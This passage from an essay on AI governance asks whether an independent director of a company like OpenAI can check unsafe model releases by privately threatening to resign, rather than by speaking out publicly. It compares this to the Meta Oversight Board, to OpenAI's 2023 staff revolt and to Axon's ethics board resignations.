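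However, the first of these criticisms also exposes the board's main weakness, which is that it depends on Meta for information. It had not learned how large cross-check was until the *Wall Street Journal* reported on it. A director has a legal right to the company's records, while an outside body has only the access that the company agrees to give it. The board also reviews posts after they have been published. A safety committee that reviewed AI models after their release might be free to report on a disaster but would have had no power to prevent it.

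### Whether a threat to resign can replace a public voice

A director may not need to criticise the company in public if she can privately threaten to resign. She might tell the chief executive that she will leave if the company releases a model without another month of tests. A professor can make this threat more credibly than someone who lives on directors' fees. If the company gives way, she reveals nothing to outsiders.

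The clearest recent example of a successful threat came in November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. He was back within days, because OpenAI could not have operated without its staff. A part-time director has less leverage, since the company can operate without her and the board can choose her replacement. She can hurt the company mainly by making customers, regulators and investors ask why she left.

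Her private threat to resign therefore depends on her being able to speak publicly, even though the threat is supposed to replace doing so. The company has much less to fear if she can say only that she is leaving for personal reasons. Her duty of confidentiality will often prevent her from explaining fully why she left, and no filing rule requires OpenAI's nonprofit to explain it for her.

Another objection is that a director can resign only once. She can threaten to resign several times, but each time she must be willing to go, and she will seldom be willing to go over something small. Suppose she thinks that staying on the board will prevent 10 units of harm, and the company makes five bad decisions that each cause 3. She would not resign to prevent 3 units if leaving meant she could no longer prevent 10, so a chief executive who understands this can make all five decisions and cause 15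 units of harm.

She can partly solve this by judging the decisions together. She could tell the chair in advance that she will resign the second time managers override the safety committee, however minor the issue. Managers would then have a reason to take even a small dispute seriously. The rule works only if they believe she would resign, which they may doubt if she has said that the danger is acute and that her seat lets her reduce it.

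Resigning together can also strengthen the threat. Axon could have quietly replaced one unhappy law professor, but not the three quarters of its ethics board who resigned together. OpenAI's safety committee is much smaller, and if its most worried members all left at once, those who remained might be the least likely to stop a release.

Even if a director's private threats always worked, the public would learn nothing from them. If she prevented three accidents by privately forcing the company to delay dangerous models, legislators might conclude from its clean record that they did not need to regulate it. That would make later accidents harder to prevent once she had left.

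Before she joins, a researcher could ask the board to promise that it will publish her own account of her reasons if she resigns over a disagreement. The board would have to publish it within four business days and could remove only technical secrets and other people's private information. Listed companies already have to publish a departing director's letter in similar circumstances, so a nonprofit that says it values independent directors would find it awkward to refuse.
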